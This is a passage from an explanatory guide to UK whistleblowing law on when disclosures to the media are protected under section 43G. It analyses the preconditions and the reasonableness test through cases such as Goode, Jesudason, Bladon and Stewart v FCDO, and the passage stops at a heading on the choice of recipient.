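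Whether "any enactment" includes an Act of Congress seems to be undecided. An employer could point out that Parliament mentioned foreign law in section 43B(2), which covers failures abroad, but not in section 43L(2). The worker could rely on the breadth of "any" and on the purpose of the exception, which applies equally to an American reward. If the employer is right, the worker does not automatically lose, but would have to persuade the tribunal that the reward was not the purpose of the report, which would be hard if the worker had filled in the claim form before making the report.

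### Fear of retaliation

A worker who meets the conditions on truth and gain still needs one of the three preconditions. The first, in section 43G(2)(a), is met if the worker reasonably believes, when making the disclosure, that the employer will subject them to a detriment if they tell the employer or a prescribed person. Because the section uses the word "will", a vague sense that complaining might go badly is unlikely to be enough.

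The royalties clerk could prove this precondition with a recent example. Perhaps a colleague queried a royalty statement last year, and within a fortnight the finance director moved him to another team and stopped his bonus. If she knew about this before she rang the newspaper, and especially if she had already mentioned it in a message to a friend, a tribunal could well accept that she expected similar treatment. She would probably fail if she could say only that the finance director was known to be difficult. She would also fail if she first heard about her colleague's treatment after the story came out, because she must have held the belief when she made the disclosure.

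A worker's earlier complaints can count against them. Korashi had complained to the trust about Mr A in 2003 and 2004, and the EAT said he suffered no detriment as a result. It thought he therefore could not reasonably have believed that he would suffer one by going to the police. This is imprecise, because the precondition concerns what would happen if the worker told the employer or a prescribed person, and the police were neither. But the reasoning also applies to disclosures to the employer, because workers who have complained safely before will find it hard to say they were too afraid to complain again.

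The EAT did not discuss Korashi's suspension at this point. Another tribunal had found that the trust unlawfully suspended him in September 2004 for bringing a race discrimination claim, and awarded him £32,600 for lost earnings and £8,000 for injury to feelings. He might have argued that an employer which had punished one kind of complaint would probably punish another. The EAT's remarks on the preconditions were not necessary to its decision, so the argument should be open to somebody else.

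The fear can also come from what happened to a colleague. In *Stewart*, it did, and the tribunal thought that a civil servant could reasonably expect an unfavourable reception (Linklaters, *Blowing the whistle to the media*). An employer can make such a fear harder to justify by running a whistleblowing procedure that staff have reason to trust. Linklaters advises companies that an effective procedure makes an external disclosure less likely to be protected.

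Two points about the wording are less certain. The detriment must come from the employer, but a worker may be more afraid of colleagues. The 2013 amendments to the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* regime introduced protection from bullying by co-workers, for which the employer can be liable, so a worker could argue that fear of such bullying is enough. A worker might also fear telling the employer but have no reason to fear telling a regulator in confidence. The precondition appears to be met, because section 43G(2)(a) covers detriment for telling the employer "or" the regulator, but an employer would certainly ask under the reasonableness test why the worker did not go to the regulator.

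### Fear of a cover-up

Section 43G(2)(b) covers a worker who reasonably believes that telling the employer is likely to lead to evidence being concealed or destroyed. It applies only if there is no prescribed person for the relevant failure. If there is one, Parliament evidently expected the worker to go to that person instead.

Suppose the publisher's finance director has the old royalty statements deleted whenever an author's agent asks to inspect the books, and the clerk has seen the emails ordering this. She has good reason to think that a complaint would also lead to records being deleted. If the publisher has only broken private contracts, there may be no prescribed person whose remit covers that failure, and she could then rely on the precondition. She could not rely on it if her only evidence was that guilty companies tend to destroy records.

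Even with the emails, she could fail because the wrongdoing was so serious. Deliberately deceiving hundreds of authors might be fraud, and the Business Secretary is a prescribed person for company fraud. The publisher could then argue that she should have reported its possible fraud to the government, which would be embarrassing but quite possibly a good argument.

The worker's belief about the list does not appear to help here, although it would under section 43F. Section 43G(2)(b) applies "in a case where no person is prescribed", which reads as a factual condition, so a worker who searches the list carefully but misses the right entry could not use this precondition. It also makes no difference whether the prescribed person has any power to secure the evidence.

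The precondition narrows each time ministers add a body to the list. Since the Security Industry Authority joined it in June 2026, a security guard who fears the firm will destroy its licensing records can no longer use that fear to justify going straight to the press.

Korashi failed on this precondition because, the EAT said, there was no evidence that he reasonably believed anyone would conceal or destroy the material. One patient's notes had gone missing during the trust's earlier investigation, but the EAT did not mention them on this point. A missing file may support a fear of concealment, but the worker would need some reason to think it was not simply lost.

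### An earlier report

The remaining precondition, in section 43G(2)(c), is that the worker has already disclosed "substantially the same information" to the employer or to a prescribed person. Workers have more control over this precondition than the others, which depend on predicting how the employer will behave. The employer need not have rejected or ignored the report, and there is no minimum waiting period, so in theory a worker could tell the employer and then a journalist an hour later. However, the reasonableness test takes into account the employer's response and how long it had to respond. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warns that this test may be difficult to satisfy if the employer had no opportunity to put things right.

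The Act does not require the earlier report to be in writing, but a worker who relies on a conversation has to prove what was said. XpertHR suggested, by analogy with a Court of Appeal decision on another employment right, that workers will probably need to identify when, where, to whom and in what terms they made a disclosure. Announcing an intention to report something is not enough. Lord Haskel, speaking for the government in 1998, thought a tribunal would probably still find that a worker had told the employer if the message went up the organisation but never reached the right person. Workers who use an anonymous hotline should keep some proof that the report was theirs.

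An earlier report to a regulator must be "in accordance with section 43F", so the worker must have met that section's conditions when making it. Telling a lawyer or a minister does not count as an earlier report, though sections 43D and 43E may protect the worker for doing so.

### Goode's letter to The Times

*Goode v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2010) shows that an earlier complaint may achieve little. Mr Goode had worked for Marks & Spencer since 1983 and managed its customer database. In July 2008 the company proposed changing its redundancy scheme from 1 September. Staff would receive twice the statutory amount for each year of service, up to 52 weeks' pay, instead of two and a half times the statutory amount, up to 70 weeks' pay. The company sent the proposal to the Business Involvement Group (BIG), which represented staff, and asked for comments. In the document, it described the scheme as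 discretionary and reserved the right to change it.

Goode saw the proposal on 30 July. He told his line manager, Mr Raichura, that he found it disgusting and asked for his opinion. Raichura seemed uninterested and told him to raise it with BIG. Goode emailed BIG's chairman the same day, saying that the company was trying to push the changes through so that it could announce redundancies soon afterwards, and that he hoped the story would leak to the press. He also emailed *The Times* to ask whether it would keep him anonymous if he supplied a story.

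He then went on holiday, where he drafted a letter to the newspaper. When he returned on 18 August, Raichura blamed him for something that had happened in his absence. Annoyed, Goode sent the letter that day with the company's proposal attached. In the letter, he described plans to reduce redundancy benefits drastically, predicted that compulsory redundancies would follow, and said there was little expectation that BIG could resist them. BIG in fact negotiated a higher limit of 62 weeks. Marks & Spencer identified Goode as the source and dismissed him on 3 September.

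Goode claimed automatically unfair dismissal. For his letter to *The Times* to be protected, he had to meet one of the three preconditions, and he relied on having already told Raichura. The Employment Tribunal rejected this, and the EAT dismissed his appeal.

Mr Justice Wilkie, giving the EAT's judgment, held that the remark to Raichura conveyed at most Goode's state of mind, namely that he was disgusted. The EAT was willing to consider the proposal itself as part of the two men's discussion. But the document only put forward changes to a discretionary scheme for consultation, so nobody could reasonably believe that it tended to show a likely breach of a legal obligation.

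Goode's barrister correctly pointed out that section 43G(2)(c) requires an earlier disclosure of substantially the same information, but does not require that earlier disclosure to qualify itself. The EAT held that Goode still lost, because the letter to *The Times* had to qualify under section 43B. If the letter qualified and Goode had given Raichura substantially the same information, his remark to Raichura would have qualified too. It had not, so either the letter did not qualify or it contained substantially different information.

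The EAT also held that the letter did not qualify. It contained facts, such as the proposal's existence and effective date, but they did not point to any breach. On appeal, Goode's barrister made two new arguments. The first was that an employer must not operate even a discretionary scheme capriciously or without proper consultation, but the letter and its attachment described a consultation with elected representatives. The second was that the company had to consult for 90 days and had allowed only about 50. The EAT called this argument "hopelessly speculative", since that duty arises only if an employer proposes to dismiss at least 20 people as redundant, and nothing in the letter revealed such a proposal.

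The Employment Tribunal had said there was no evidence that it was reasonable for Goode to go to the newspaper. The EAT thought the tribunal had not examined this point with enough energy or rigour, and would have been inclined to allow the appeal if this had been the only reason for rejecting the claim.

### How far *Goode* still goes

Wilkie relied on the distinction between information and allegation in *Cavendish Munro*, which the Court of Appeal later loosened in *Kilraine*. Goode would probably still have lost under the looser approach. "Disgusting" has no more factual content than the complaint of "inappropriate behaviour" that failed in *Kilraine*, and the EAT had already read the remark together with the document that prompted it.

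The dilemma is more open to question, because whether a disclosure qualifies depends on what the worker believes as well as on the information. The EAT accepted that it was impossible to conceive of a qualifying disclosure to an outsider that repeated a non-qualifying one to the employer. But the royalties clerk could send her figures to the finance director in January because she thinks there is a software fault, then realise in March that they show a breach of contract and send the same figures to a newspaper. The January email would not qualify, even though it contained the same information, because she did not then believe that it tended to show a relevant failure.

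The 2013 reform made such cases easier to imagine, because a worker may first raise something as a private grievance and only later see a public interest in it. Under the wording of section 43G(2)(c), the January email should count as an earlier report, but *Goode* is against her and Employment Tribunals have to follow the EAT. She would be wise to write to the finance director again in March and say this time what she thinks the figures show.

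Goode's email to BIG might have served him better as the earlier report than his remark to Raichura, because in it he at least stated what he thought the company was planning. He did not rely on the email for this purpose. Doing so would have been difficult because BIG represented the staff, and nothing in the judgment suggests that it received complaints on the company's behalf. Workers who have told only a union or staff representative face the same difficulty, unless their employer's procedure authorises them to report that way.

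### Adding to the earlier report

Under section 43G(4), a later disclosure can still be of substantially the same information even if it also covers what anybody did, or failed to do, as a result of the earlier one. If the royalties clerk reports the underpayments in January and hears nothing by June, she can tell the newspaper about both the underpayments and the months of silence. She can add that the finance director moved her to another department after she complained. Without this rule, an employer could argue that including its failure to act made the later disclosure substantially different.

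The subsection does not mention new evidence or new examples of the same wrongdoing. Whether they change the information substantially is a question of degree, and *Korashi* suggests that fairly modest additions may be enough. Korashi's earlier complaint to the trust had covered two of Mr A's patients who died at around the same time, and his report to the police added two more deaths. The EAT, citing *Goode*, said that this was not substantially the same information, though here too it did not need to decide the point.

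A strict approach is easier to defend for separate deaths, each with its own facts, than for further instances of one practice. If the clerk reported 50 underpaid authors in January and has found 60 by June, all with the same unexplained cut from 10% to 8%, the employer already knows about the problem. But if she had also discovered that the publisher was hiding foreign sales, she would need to tell the publisher or a prescribed person about that before she told the newspaper, if she wanted to rely on an earlier report.

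## When it is reasonable to go public

Section 43G(1)(e) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* also requires that making the disclosure was reasonable "in all the circumstances of the case". A worker who has good grounds for believing everything in the disclosure, wants nothing in return and has told the employer first can still fail this test because of whom they told and when. For example, a technician who is right about a faulty fire alarm may act unreasonably by ringing a newspaper the evening before engineers come to replace it.

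Section 43G(3) lists six matters that a tribunal must consider:

- the identity of the recipient;
- the seriousness of the relevant failure;
- whether the failure is continuing or is likely to occur in the future;
- whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else;
- after an earlier report, what the employer or prescribed person did about it, or might reasonably be expected to have done;
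- after an earlier report to the employer, whether the worker followed any procedure that the employer had authorised.

Parliament did not assign weights to these factors, so one strong factor can outweigh several weak ones. The last two apply only if the worker relies on an earlier report as the precondition. If the worker relies on fear of retaliation or of a cover-up, the tribunal considers the first four and anything else it thinks relevant, which may well include why the worker did not go to a regulator.

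### The recipient

A royalties clerk who finds that her publisher is underpaying authors might take her figures to an authors' association, a national newspaper or her followers on TikTok. Going to the association is the easiest to justify, because its members are losing the money and it can press the publisher to show its accounts. The newspaper cannot recover anyone's royalties, but a reporter will probably check the figures and ask the publisher for comment. Nobody would check a TikTok video before it went out, and most of the people who saw it would have no stake in the royalties.

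Linklaters expects tribunals to ask whether the employer or a regulator was better placed to investigate, and thinks the media will almost always be the least appropriate recipient. The facts of a case can change that. If the association's treasurer were also the publisher's finance director, the newspaper might be the more sensible choice. In *Stewart*, the tribunal accepted the BBC as a reasonable recipient because a colleague had already made the concerns public and ministers were disputing them.

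*Mr A Dunn v Altrad Services Limited* might have given some guidance on social media. Dunn, an insulation engineer at the Grangemouth petrochemical complex, posted a TikTok video of about five minutes in July 2023. Anyone could watch it, and it prominently showed his employer's branding. The Employment Tribunal did not have to decide whether posting it was reasonable, because the video did not satisfy section 43B.

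### Seriousness and the risk of repetition

The clerk can easily explain why she thought the matter deserved a newspaper's attention if the publisher is withholding a fifth of what it owes to several hundred authors, but she will struggle if it is rounding each payment down to the nearest pound. Seriousness also affects how long a worker has to wait before going outside the company, since a danger to life may justify doing so within days.

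The next factor is whether publicity could still prevent anything. If the next royalty statements go out in three weeks and will repeat the underpayment, a newspaper story might stop that, which counts in the clerk's favour. This factor would count against her if the publisher had corrected its software two years ago and repaid everyone. The case is harder if the publisher corrected the software but never told the authors what it still owed them. The clerk could say that the failure continues while the money is outstanding, and that seems right, because the publisher is still in breach of its contracts.

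### Other people's confidences

The confidentiality factor concerns duties the employer owes to others, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. The worker's own promise of secrecy to the employer is not a listed factor. An employer could argue that it counts as one of the other circumstances, but the argument would be circular, because under section 43J the promise cannot prevent a protected disclosure.

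If the clerk sends the newspaper a spreadsheet of authors' names, earnings and bank details, she discloses information that the publisher ought to keep private, and the bank details add nothing to the story. The publisher would have much less to complain about if she replaced the names with numbers, or used the statements of three authors who had agreed to help her. A breach of confidence does not automatically remove protection. If a nurse's only proof that a ward falsified its charts is the charts themselves, she might still act reasonably by showing them to someone, especially if she blacks out anything that identifies patients.

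### What happened after the earlier report

Suppose the clerk reports the underpayments in January, the finance director thanks her, and in June the next statements go out at the same low rate with no explanation. She then has a good case for approaching the newspaper. Her case would be much weaker if the publisher had appointed outside auditors in February and she had rung the newspaper in March, before they could report. Under the words "might reasonably be expected to have taken", an employer gets credit for likely action it has not yet had time to take. A worker can also rely on those words if the employer did something, but much less than the problem called for.

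The Act does not deal specifically with an employer that investigates without telling the worker. The investigation is "action" that a tribunal must consider, but it is hard to see how a worker could act unreasonably by not taking into account an investigation she could not have known about. Her safest course is to ask the employer in writing what it has done before contacting anyone else.

Dunn had complained about pay through his employer's grievance procedure, and the employer rejected his claim for bank holiday pay at the first stage. He posted the video 13 days after his appeal meeting, before he had the result. If the tribunal had reached the reasonableness test, the timing would have counted against him, but it would not necessarily have defeated his claim, because section 43G does not require a worker to exhaust every internal appeal.

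### The employer's procedure

Suppose the publisher's policy is that staff should email the company secretary. If the clerk did so, the last factor favours her. If she only mentioned the royalties to her manager in the lift, she still meets the precondition of having told her employer, but the factor counts against her. It should not count for much if following the policy would have meant reporting to the finance director, whom she suspected, or if nobody had shown her the policy.

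This factor concerns how the worker made the disclosure to the employer, so a staff handbook rule against speaking to journalists is irrelevant to it.

### A nurse who did not wait

The Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *ALM Medical Services Ltd v. Bladon* (2001) shows how several of these factors can work together. Mr Bladon became a charge nurse at an ALM nursing home in June 1999. On 22 August he faxed complaints about residents' care to Mr Sinclair, personal assistant to Dr Matta, who in effect owned the business. Sinclair was about to go on holiday. On 31 August Bladon repeated his complaints by phone to the local Social Services Inspectorate.

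Inspectors visited the home and required Matta to deal with several concerns. On 10 September Matta gave Bladon a written warning for reporting them, and dismissed him six days later. The Employment Tribunal awarded Bladon £10,000 for the warning and about £13,000 for the dismissal.

The EAT held that the tribunal was entitled to find the telephone call reasonable, rejecting ALM's argument that the only reasonable course was to wait until Sinclair came back. Patients were at risk, and one of Bladon's complaints was that staff were not keeping medication records. The EAT found it hard to imagine a more obviously important concern for a nursing home worker than the care of the residents.

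The earlier-report precondition requires the two disclosures to contain substantially the same information, and ALM also argued that the call and the fax did not. The EAT said tribunals should take a broad, common-sense view and not compare the two disclosures in fine detail. Both concerned failures of care that put residents at risk, and it did not matter whether the examples were the same, similar or additional. This approach is more generous to workers than the EAT's later remarks in *Korashi*, and it would help a worker who has added new examples of the same problem.

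But in July 2002 the Court of Appeal allowed ALM's appeal against Bladon's victory and sent the case to a fresh tribunal, according to *ALM Medical Services Ltd v. Bladon* (2002), a summary by the employment barristers at Old Square Chambers. The first Employment Tribunal had refused to hear some of ALM's witnesses, although their evidence was relevant to whether the external disclosure was reasonable, whether Bladon had acted in good faith and why he was dismissed.

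The EAT's remarks are a helpful illustration but weak authority. The EAT made them at a preliminary hearing where only ALM's barrister spoke, and it was approving a finding that the Employment Tribunal had made without hearing all the evidence. The remarks also don't suggest that a worker could go to a newspaper after nine days, since Bladon had told a public inspectorate that could visit the home. A nurse in an English care home today could avoid the reasonableness test by going to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which is a prescribed person.

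*Bladon* establishes that a tribunal must hear both sides on each condition of protection. It was the first case under the 1998 Act to reach the Court of Appeal, according to *ALM Medical Services Ltd v Bladon*, a commentary by the trade union law firm Thompsons. The court held that the critical issue in a whistleblowing claim is whether the evidence satisfies all the requirements for a protected disclosure. In an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, the tribunal instead asks whether the employer's response fell within a range of reasonable responses.

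The court also recommended a preliminary hearing in every such case to identify the issues in dispute. Thompsons thought this would on balance help workers, because it would put the alleged disclosures on record before anyone gave evidence. But a worker who leaves an argument out of the list of issues may be unable to use it later, as the next case on reasonableness shows.

### Jesudason's complaints about Alder Hey

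Mr Jesudason, a consultant paediatric surgeon, worked for the University of Liverpool and from 2006 also held an honorary contract with the NHS trust that runs Alder Hey, a children's hospital. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr E Jesudason v Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust* (2018) describes how, between March 2009 and November 2012, he criticised other surgeons' competence and conduct and complained of bullying and racial prejudice in the department. The trust accepted that nearly all of these early disclosures were protected.

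In January 2011 the trust asked the Royal College of Surgeons to review the department. The College reported in August that surgical care did not fall below the general standard of acceptable practice in the UK. But in five of the 20 cases that witnesses had identified, it found that the care was below the best standard or the hospital's oversight seemed weak. It also criticised the department as too defensive and found fault with the trust's whistleblowing policy. Jesudason was unhappy with the result.

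In July 2012 he obtained an injunction to stop the trust convening a panel to consider ending his contract. The case came to trial in December. Under cross-examination, he admitted giving documents obtained through the litigation to the press. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins identifies the recipient as the magazine *Private Eye*. He dropped the case, paid the trust £100,000 in costs, withdrew his outstanding grievances and resigned.

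The following year he took his complaints outside the trust again. Lewis and colleagues list the disclosures on which he later relied:

- a letter of 5 September 2013 to Margaret Hodge MP, who chaired the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, with copies to the Health Secretary, the chair of the CQC and others;
- disclosures to Channel 4 on 10 September and 21 October 2013;
- a disclosure to the BBC on 29 April 2014;
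- a speech to the British Medical Association on 23 June 2014;
- a presentation to a European body of paediatric societies in October 2014.

The trust accepted that the copy of the letter sent to the CQC was a second-tier disclosure. The others were all wider disclosures. MPs are prescribed persons now, but they were not when Jesudason wrote to Hodge.

### Why the Employment Tribunal found against him

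Jesudason had already told the trust most of what he told the broadcasters, so he could rely on that earlier disclosure. The tribunal held, however, that it was not reasonable for him to repeat his complaints to other organisations, because they contained "little if anything new". The College had reported on the allegations, and the trust was working through its action plan appropriately, so the failures were unlikely to continue or recur.

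A worker who repeats information from an earlier report satisfies the earlier-report precondition, but invites the objection that the complaints are old and so going public is unreasonable. Whether it is reasonable must depend on what happened between the two disclosures. Repetition is easy to justify if the employer ignored the first report, but hard if it commissioned an outside review and accepted the recommendations.

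The tribunal also thought the failures had become less serious because the allegations were old. This is less convincing. A botched operation is just as serious five years later, although speaking out may be less likely to protect the next patient. That likelihood is a separate factor on the statutory list, so the tribunal risked counting it twice.

The tribunal then considered the reputations of the trust and its staff. Reputation is not on the list, but the tribunal could consider it because the test covers all the circumstances. Many of the allegations were personal attacks on named surgeons, and the tribunal thought that the trust was entitled to protect its employees because it had responded properly to the earlier disclosures. However, almost every disclosure to the media damages somebody's reputation, so this factor should rarely be decisive unless the employer has already dealt with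 the problem.

The tribunal accepted that Jesudason's earlier criticisms were partly right, and found that the trust had overstated its case in letters describing his allegations as "completely without foundation". He lost mainly because the trust had by then acted on the criticisms that were right. The tribunal rejected the trust's further argument that he was acting as a campaigner rather than as a former employee blowing the whistle.

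### The Court of Appeal's approach

The EAT dismissed Jesudason's appeal in 2018, and so did the Court of Appeal in 2020. According to Lewis and colleagues, Sir Patrick Elias, who gave the Court of Appeal's only substantive judgment, described disclosure to outside bodies as a last resort, justified only where telling the employer or a regulator would not be adequate or appropriate.

Elias accepted that section 43G can protect a worker even if the employer or regulator has dealt with the earlier report. What the employer has done, or could reasonably be expected to do, is "highly relevant". It will often be unreasonable to go elsewhere if the employer has dealt with the matter, but a worker can still argue that an exception is justified. Elias also confirmed that the six listed factors are not exhaustive, and that reasonableness is essentially a question of fact for the Employment Tribunal.

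#### No hindsight

One of Jesudason's allegations was that two colleagues had made false claims about the mental health of another surgeon at the hospital, and that the trust had concealed evidence of their role when that surgeon brought his own tribunal claim. The EAT concluded that the accusation of a cover-up was unfounded, and partly for that reason thought the allegation could not have helped Jesudason show that his disclosures were reasonable.

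Elias criticised this reasoning. If a worker reasonably believed that an allegation was substantially true, it was not necessarily unreasonable to make it just because it later turned out to be wrong. A tribunal has to judge the disclosure from the worker's position on the day it was made. Suppose a nurse tells a journalist in March that a ward is missing doses, and in June an inspector traces the gaps to a printing fault. The June finding does not by itself make her disclosure unreasonable, though it may lead the tribunal to ask whether she had good grounds for her belief.

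The same logic should apply when events favour the worker. If the clerk contacts a newspaper before the publisher has had a real chance to respond, she can hardly justify it by pointing out that the publisher then did nothing for a year. But she could reasonably say that the publisher's earlier conduct had already made inaction likely.

#### One good point among many bad ones

Elias did not accept that the complaints about the other surgeon were insignificant, but he thought it fanciful that they could have changed the result, because most of what Jesudason had disclosed was old, false or both. The disclosures included plainly false accounts of how he came to resign and of six-figure offers to keep him quiet. The ban on hindsight gave Jesudason little help with these, since he presumably knew the circumstances of his own resignation when he described them.

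Elias said that a whistleblower "must take some responsibility for the way in which complaints or concerns are framed". The reasonableness test allows tribunals to refuse protection to an irresponsible disclosure, even if it contains one issue that might have been reasonable to raise.

This overlaps with the EAT's suggestion in *Korashi* that a worker must reasonably believe every allegation to be substantially true, but the two rules exclude different disclosures. If the clerk sends a newspaper ten accurate complaints, nine of which the publisher resolved years ago, she meets even the strict rule on truth but may still fail on reasonableness. If only one had been resolved, *Jesudason* does not require the tribunal to reject the whole disclosure, because Elias was describing "a host of complaints" that the worker had no justification for taking to the media.

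It seems much safer to send the unresolved complaint by itself. The tribunals in *Jesudason* had a dated list of communications, and each had to qualify for protection separately. A short letter to the BBC about only the alleged cover-up would at least have required a tribunal to decide whether that complaint justified going to a broadcaster.

#### Copies to other people

Jesudason also argued that because his letter to Hodge was protected in the CQC's hands, it must be protected in the hands of everyone else who received it. Old Square Chambers' *Court of Appeal considers causation and the reach of s.43G in Jesudason* (2020) reports that the court called this argument "fallacious". Accepting it would undermine the safeguards in Part IVA, because a worker could protect a disclosure to anyone by adding a regulator to the list of recipients.

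A tribunal has to examine each recipient separately. If a care worker emails the CQC and copies in her manager and a journalist, she has made disclosures in all three tiers. The disclosures to the CQC and her manager may well be protected while the one to the journalist is not. If her employer dismisses her mainly because she copied in the journalist, the protection for the other two disclosures may not save her claim. She gains nothing legally by copying in the journalist, and she may lose the chance to show that the CQC had time to act first.

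### What an appeal can change

The EAT and the Court of Appeal do not decide afresh whether a disclosure was reasonable. A worker or employer who appeals because they think the tribunal gave too much weight to one factor generally has to show that its conclusion was perverse, meaning that no reasonable tribunal could have reached it. In *Bladon*, the EAT asked whether the tribunal had been perverse to call the nurse's disclosure reasonable, and quickly decided that it had not.

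Jesudason's appeal shows how hard this is even when the tribunal's reasoning has a gap. The tribunal had said the College's report dealt with all his concerns. But the College had expressly declined to "substantially revisit" the other surgeon's case, and it could not have considered a later allegation that the trust had put the report on a computer drive open to all staff. Jesudason argued that the tribunal could not rationally treat these matters as resolved when nobody had investigated them.

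The EAT answered that he had not relied on either point when he argued that his disclosures were reasonable. His lawyers had mentioned both elsewhere in their closing submissions, but their very short passage on reasonableness said only that he had gone first to his employer, then to professional regulators and only then to the media. The EAT held that, in a case with 17 days of oral evidence and about 2,500 pages of documents, the tribunal was entitled to expect lawyers to make each point explicitly where it was relevant. The Court of Appeal agreed that it was too late to raise the alleged failure to investigate the cover-up.

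That result is harsh for a worker whose lawyers put an argument under the wrong heading, but it is a useful guide to preparing a claim. For each recipient, the worker should set out what remained unresolved on the date of the disclosure and tie it to the factors in section 43G(3), because a general account of the employer's misconduct is not enough.

An appeal is more likely to succeed if the tribunal used the wrong test or an unfair process. The appeal in *Bladon* succeeded because the tribunal had excluded relevant evidence. A tribunal would also make a legal error if it treated the six factors as a complete list, ignored one that plainly applied, or judged the worker with hindsight. Poor reasoning may also be enough, as the EAT's criticism of the tribunal in *Goode* suggests.

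Even then, an appeal fails if the error made no difference to the outcome. Elias criticised the EAT's use of hindsight but dismissed the appeal because he was satisfied that the outcome would have been the same. A party who wins an appeal may get only a new hearing, as ALM did.

Two tribunals could therefore reach opposite conclusions on reasonableness from similar facts, and both decisions could be upheld on appeal. So past cases are an uncertain guide for a worker deciding whether to contact a journalist.

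## Media disclosures that won protection

Workers have sometimes persuaded a tribunal that going to the press was reasonable. A countryside warden did so after leaking a report to his local newspaper, as did a Foreign Office official after giving the BBC an anonymous interview. Both cases were decided by Employment Tribunals, so neither sets a binding precedent, but they show what evidence has been enough.

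### A warden and a landfill

Peter Collins worked for 18 years as a warden for the National Trust, a conservation charity. His area included Trow Quarry, a beauty spot in South Tyneside on top of a 1950s landfill. By the mid-2000s the landfill was eroding, and a report had found high levels of poisonous chemicals in it. According to HoldtheFrontPage's *Gazette claims press freedom victory as whistle-blower is cleared over leak*, South Tyneside Council kept the report for more than a year before giving it to the Trust, which owned the land. When Collins read it, he was horrified that his managers did not intend to close the site. He secretly gave the report to the *Shields Gazette*, which published it.

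The Trust sacked Collins for breaching its rules on dealing with the press, and he lost the Trust-owned cottage he lived in. The Employment Tribunal held that the dismissal was unfair. It found that he was "genuinely worried about the public having access to the site" and that it was reasonable for him to tell the press.

Neither HoldtheFrontPage nor Press Gazette, a trade magazine for journalists, reported whether the tribunal relied on section 43G or section 43H. Both sections require the disclosure to be reasonable, so the finding fits either. Under section 43G, Collins would also have needed to meet one of three preconditions, most obviously an earlier report to his employer. For that, he must have told the Trust substantially the same thing himself, even though it already had the document. He could have done so by pointing out the chemicals to his managers, because drawing attention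 to known information counts as disclosing it. Under section 43H, he would not have needed to meet a precondition if the tribunal thought that poisons in a public beauty spot were an exceptionally serious failure.

The facts fit the reasonableness test well. The danger appeared to be continuing, and his employer did not plan to close the site. A local newspaper was also a sensible recipient, because its readers walked there and could protect themselves by staying away.

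Collins won even though the danger may have been smaller than he feared. The *Gazette*'s coverage prompted the council to release an "interpretative report" that downgraded the risks. A special commission of councillors then ruled that the site was safe and called the coverage over the top, which the newspaper's editor disputed. The councillors had a stake in the matter, although they also criticised their own council for holding on to the original report for so long. In any case, tribunals must not judge a whistleblower's belief with hindsight, and a warden has a better basis for his belief about chemicals when he passes on experts' findings than when he relies on his own theory.

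### The evacuation of Kabul

*Stewart v Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025) is much better documented. Josie Stewart had been a civil servant since 2015 and had worked at the British embassy in Kabul. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, she volunteered for the Afghan crisis centre at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), Britain's foreign ministry. The Employment Tribunal (2023) recorded in a preliminary ruling that, by her account, she worked there from 23 August to 8 September. Her team decided individual applications from people who might be eligible to come to Britain.

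Raphael Marshall, a more junior official, raised concerns about the evacuation internally and later resigned. He then told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that the FCDO had handled it chaotically. *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case* (Markson, 2025) reports that Dominic Raab, Foreign Secretary during the evacuation, called Marshall's testimony "inaccurate". Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, said it was "complete nonsense" that he had intervened to prioritise Nowzad, an animal charity in Kabul. Stewart also read media comments that Marshall was only one person, and fairly junior, so it was his word against Raab's.

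On 7 December 2021 Stewart gave an anonymous interview to Sima Kotecha, a journalist at the BBC's *Newsnight*. She confirmed much of Marshall's account. According to a podcast by the legal publisher Lefevre, she said that the response had been chaotic and that people had most probably died as a result.

Kotecha contacted Stewart again in January 2022 about a story that the government had put animals before people. Stewart sent her screenshots of two internal emails that the FCDO had classified as Official Sensitive. Both sides later agreed that the emails showed no decision to put animals first. Press Gazette's *Foreign Office whistleblower sacked after being outed by BBC journalist* (2024) reports that Stewart believed they showed Johnson had intervened to help the charity's staff and had lied about it.

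On 27 January Kotecha tweeted images of the emails and accidentally left enough of Stewart's email address visible to identify her. The FCDO suspended Stewart on 1 February and revoked her security clearance six days later. It dismissed her with effect from 9 September on the ground that she could not do any of its jobs without clearance. Stewart told the tribunal that she had been "foolish and naive" not to redact the emails fully herself, but did not think she had done the wrong thing.

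### Why it was reasonable to go to the BBC

Stewart argued that her disclosures tended to show a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to people's health or safety, and concealment. She relied on section 43G or, alternatively, section 43H. The FCDO disputed that she believed the disclosures were in the public interest, that she had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and that it was reasonable to go to a journalist.

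According to Protect's *Can civil servants ever blow the whistle to the press?*, the FCDO also took the much broader position that there was no conceivable situation in which its staff could disclose information to a journalist in the public interest. Protect, the whistleblowing charity formerly called Public Concern at Work, supported Stewart, but its criticism of this position is hard to answer because Part IVA applies to civil servants and section 43G does not rule out any recipient, including journalists. The FCDO's argument that Stewart had not met the conditions was stronger.

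Hall's *Afghanistan evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case against FCDO* reports that the tribunal found a "clear public interest" in whether the evacuation was effective and fair, because the lives of people who had helped NATO were potentially at stake. The tribunal also thought Stewart reasonably believed that her disclosure was in the public interest, because the Prime Minister and Foreign Secretary were denying things she believed to be true from what she had seen at work.

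#### The precondition

Stewart had not taken her concerns to the FCDO before she spoke to the BBC. Marshall had, but section 43G(2)(c) requires an earlier disclosure by the same worker, so she could not rely on his. His experience could still help her show that she feared retaliation. According to Linklaters, she inferred that he had resigned under pressure. She also told the tribunal that the FCDO had a culture of silencing concerns and ostracising people who raised them.

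The tribunal accepted that Stewart could reasonably expect what Linklaters calls an "unfavourable reception". This is looser than the statutory wording, which requires a reasonable belief that the employer will subject the worker to a detriment. A manager who listens politely to a complaint and disagrees has received it unfavourably, but has not subjected the worker to a detriment. Ostracism or pressure to resign would be a detriment, and Stewart had evidence of both. A worker who can show only that managers would have disliked the complaint may not be able to rely on *Stewart*.

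The FCDO also had a reasonable point about its internal channels. It had set up a "lessons learned" exercise after the evacuation, and Stewart refused to take part because she thought the response had been "unforgivably bad" and the exercise would be a "whitewash". A tribunal could have held this against her, since the exercise was a chance to tell her employer what she knew. But the department's top official, Philip Barton, had defended its handling of the evacuation, as had Raab and Johnson, and it would have been hard for someone further down the organisation to contradict them in an internal review.

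#### The choice of recipient

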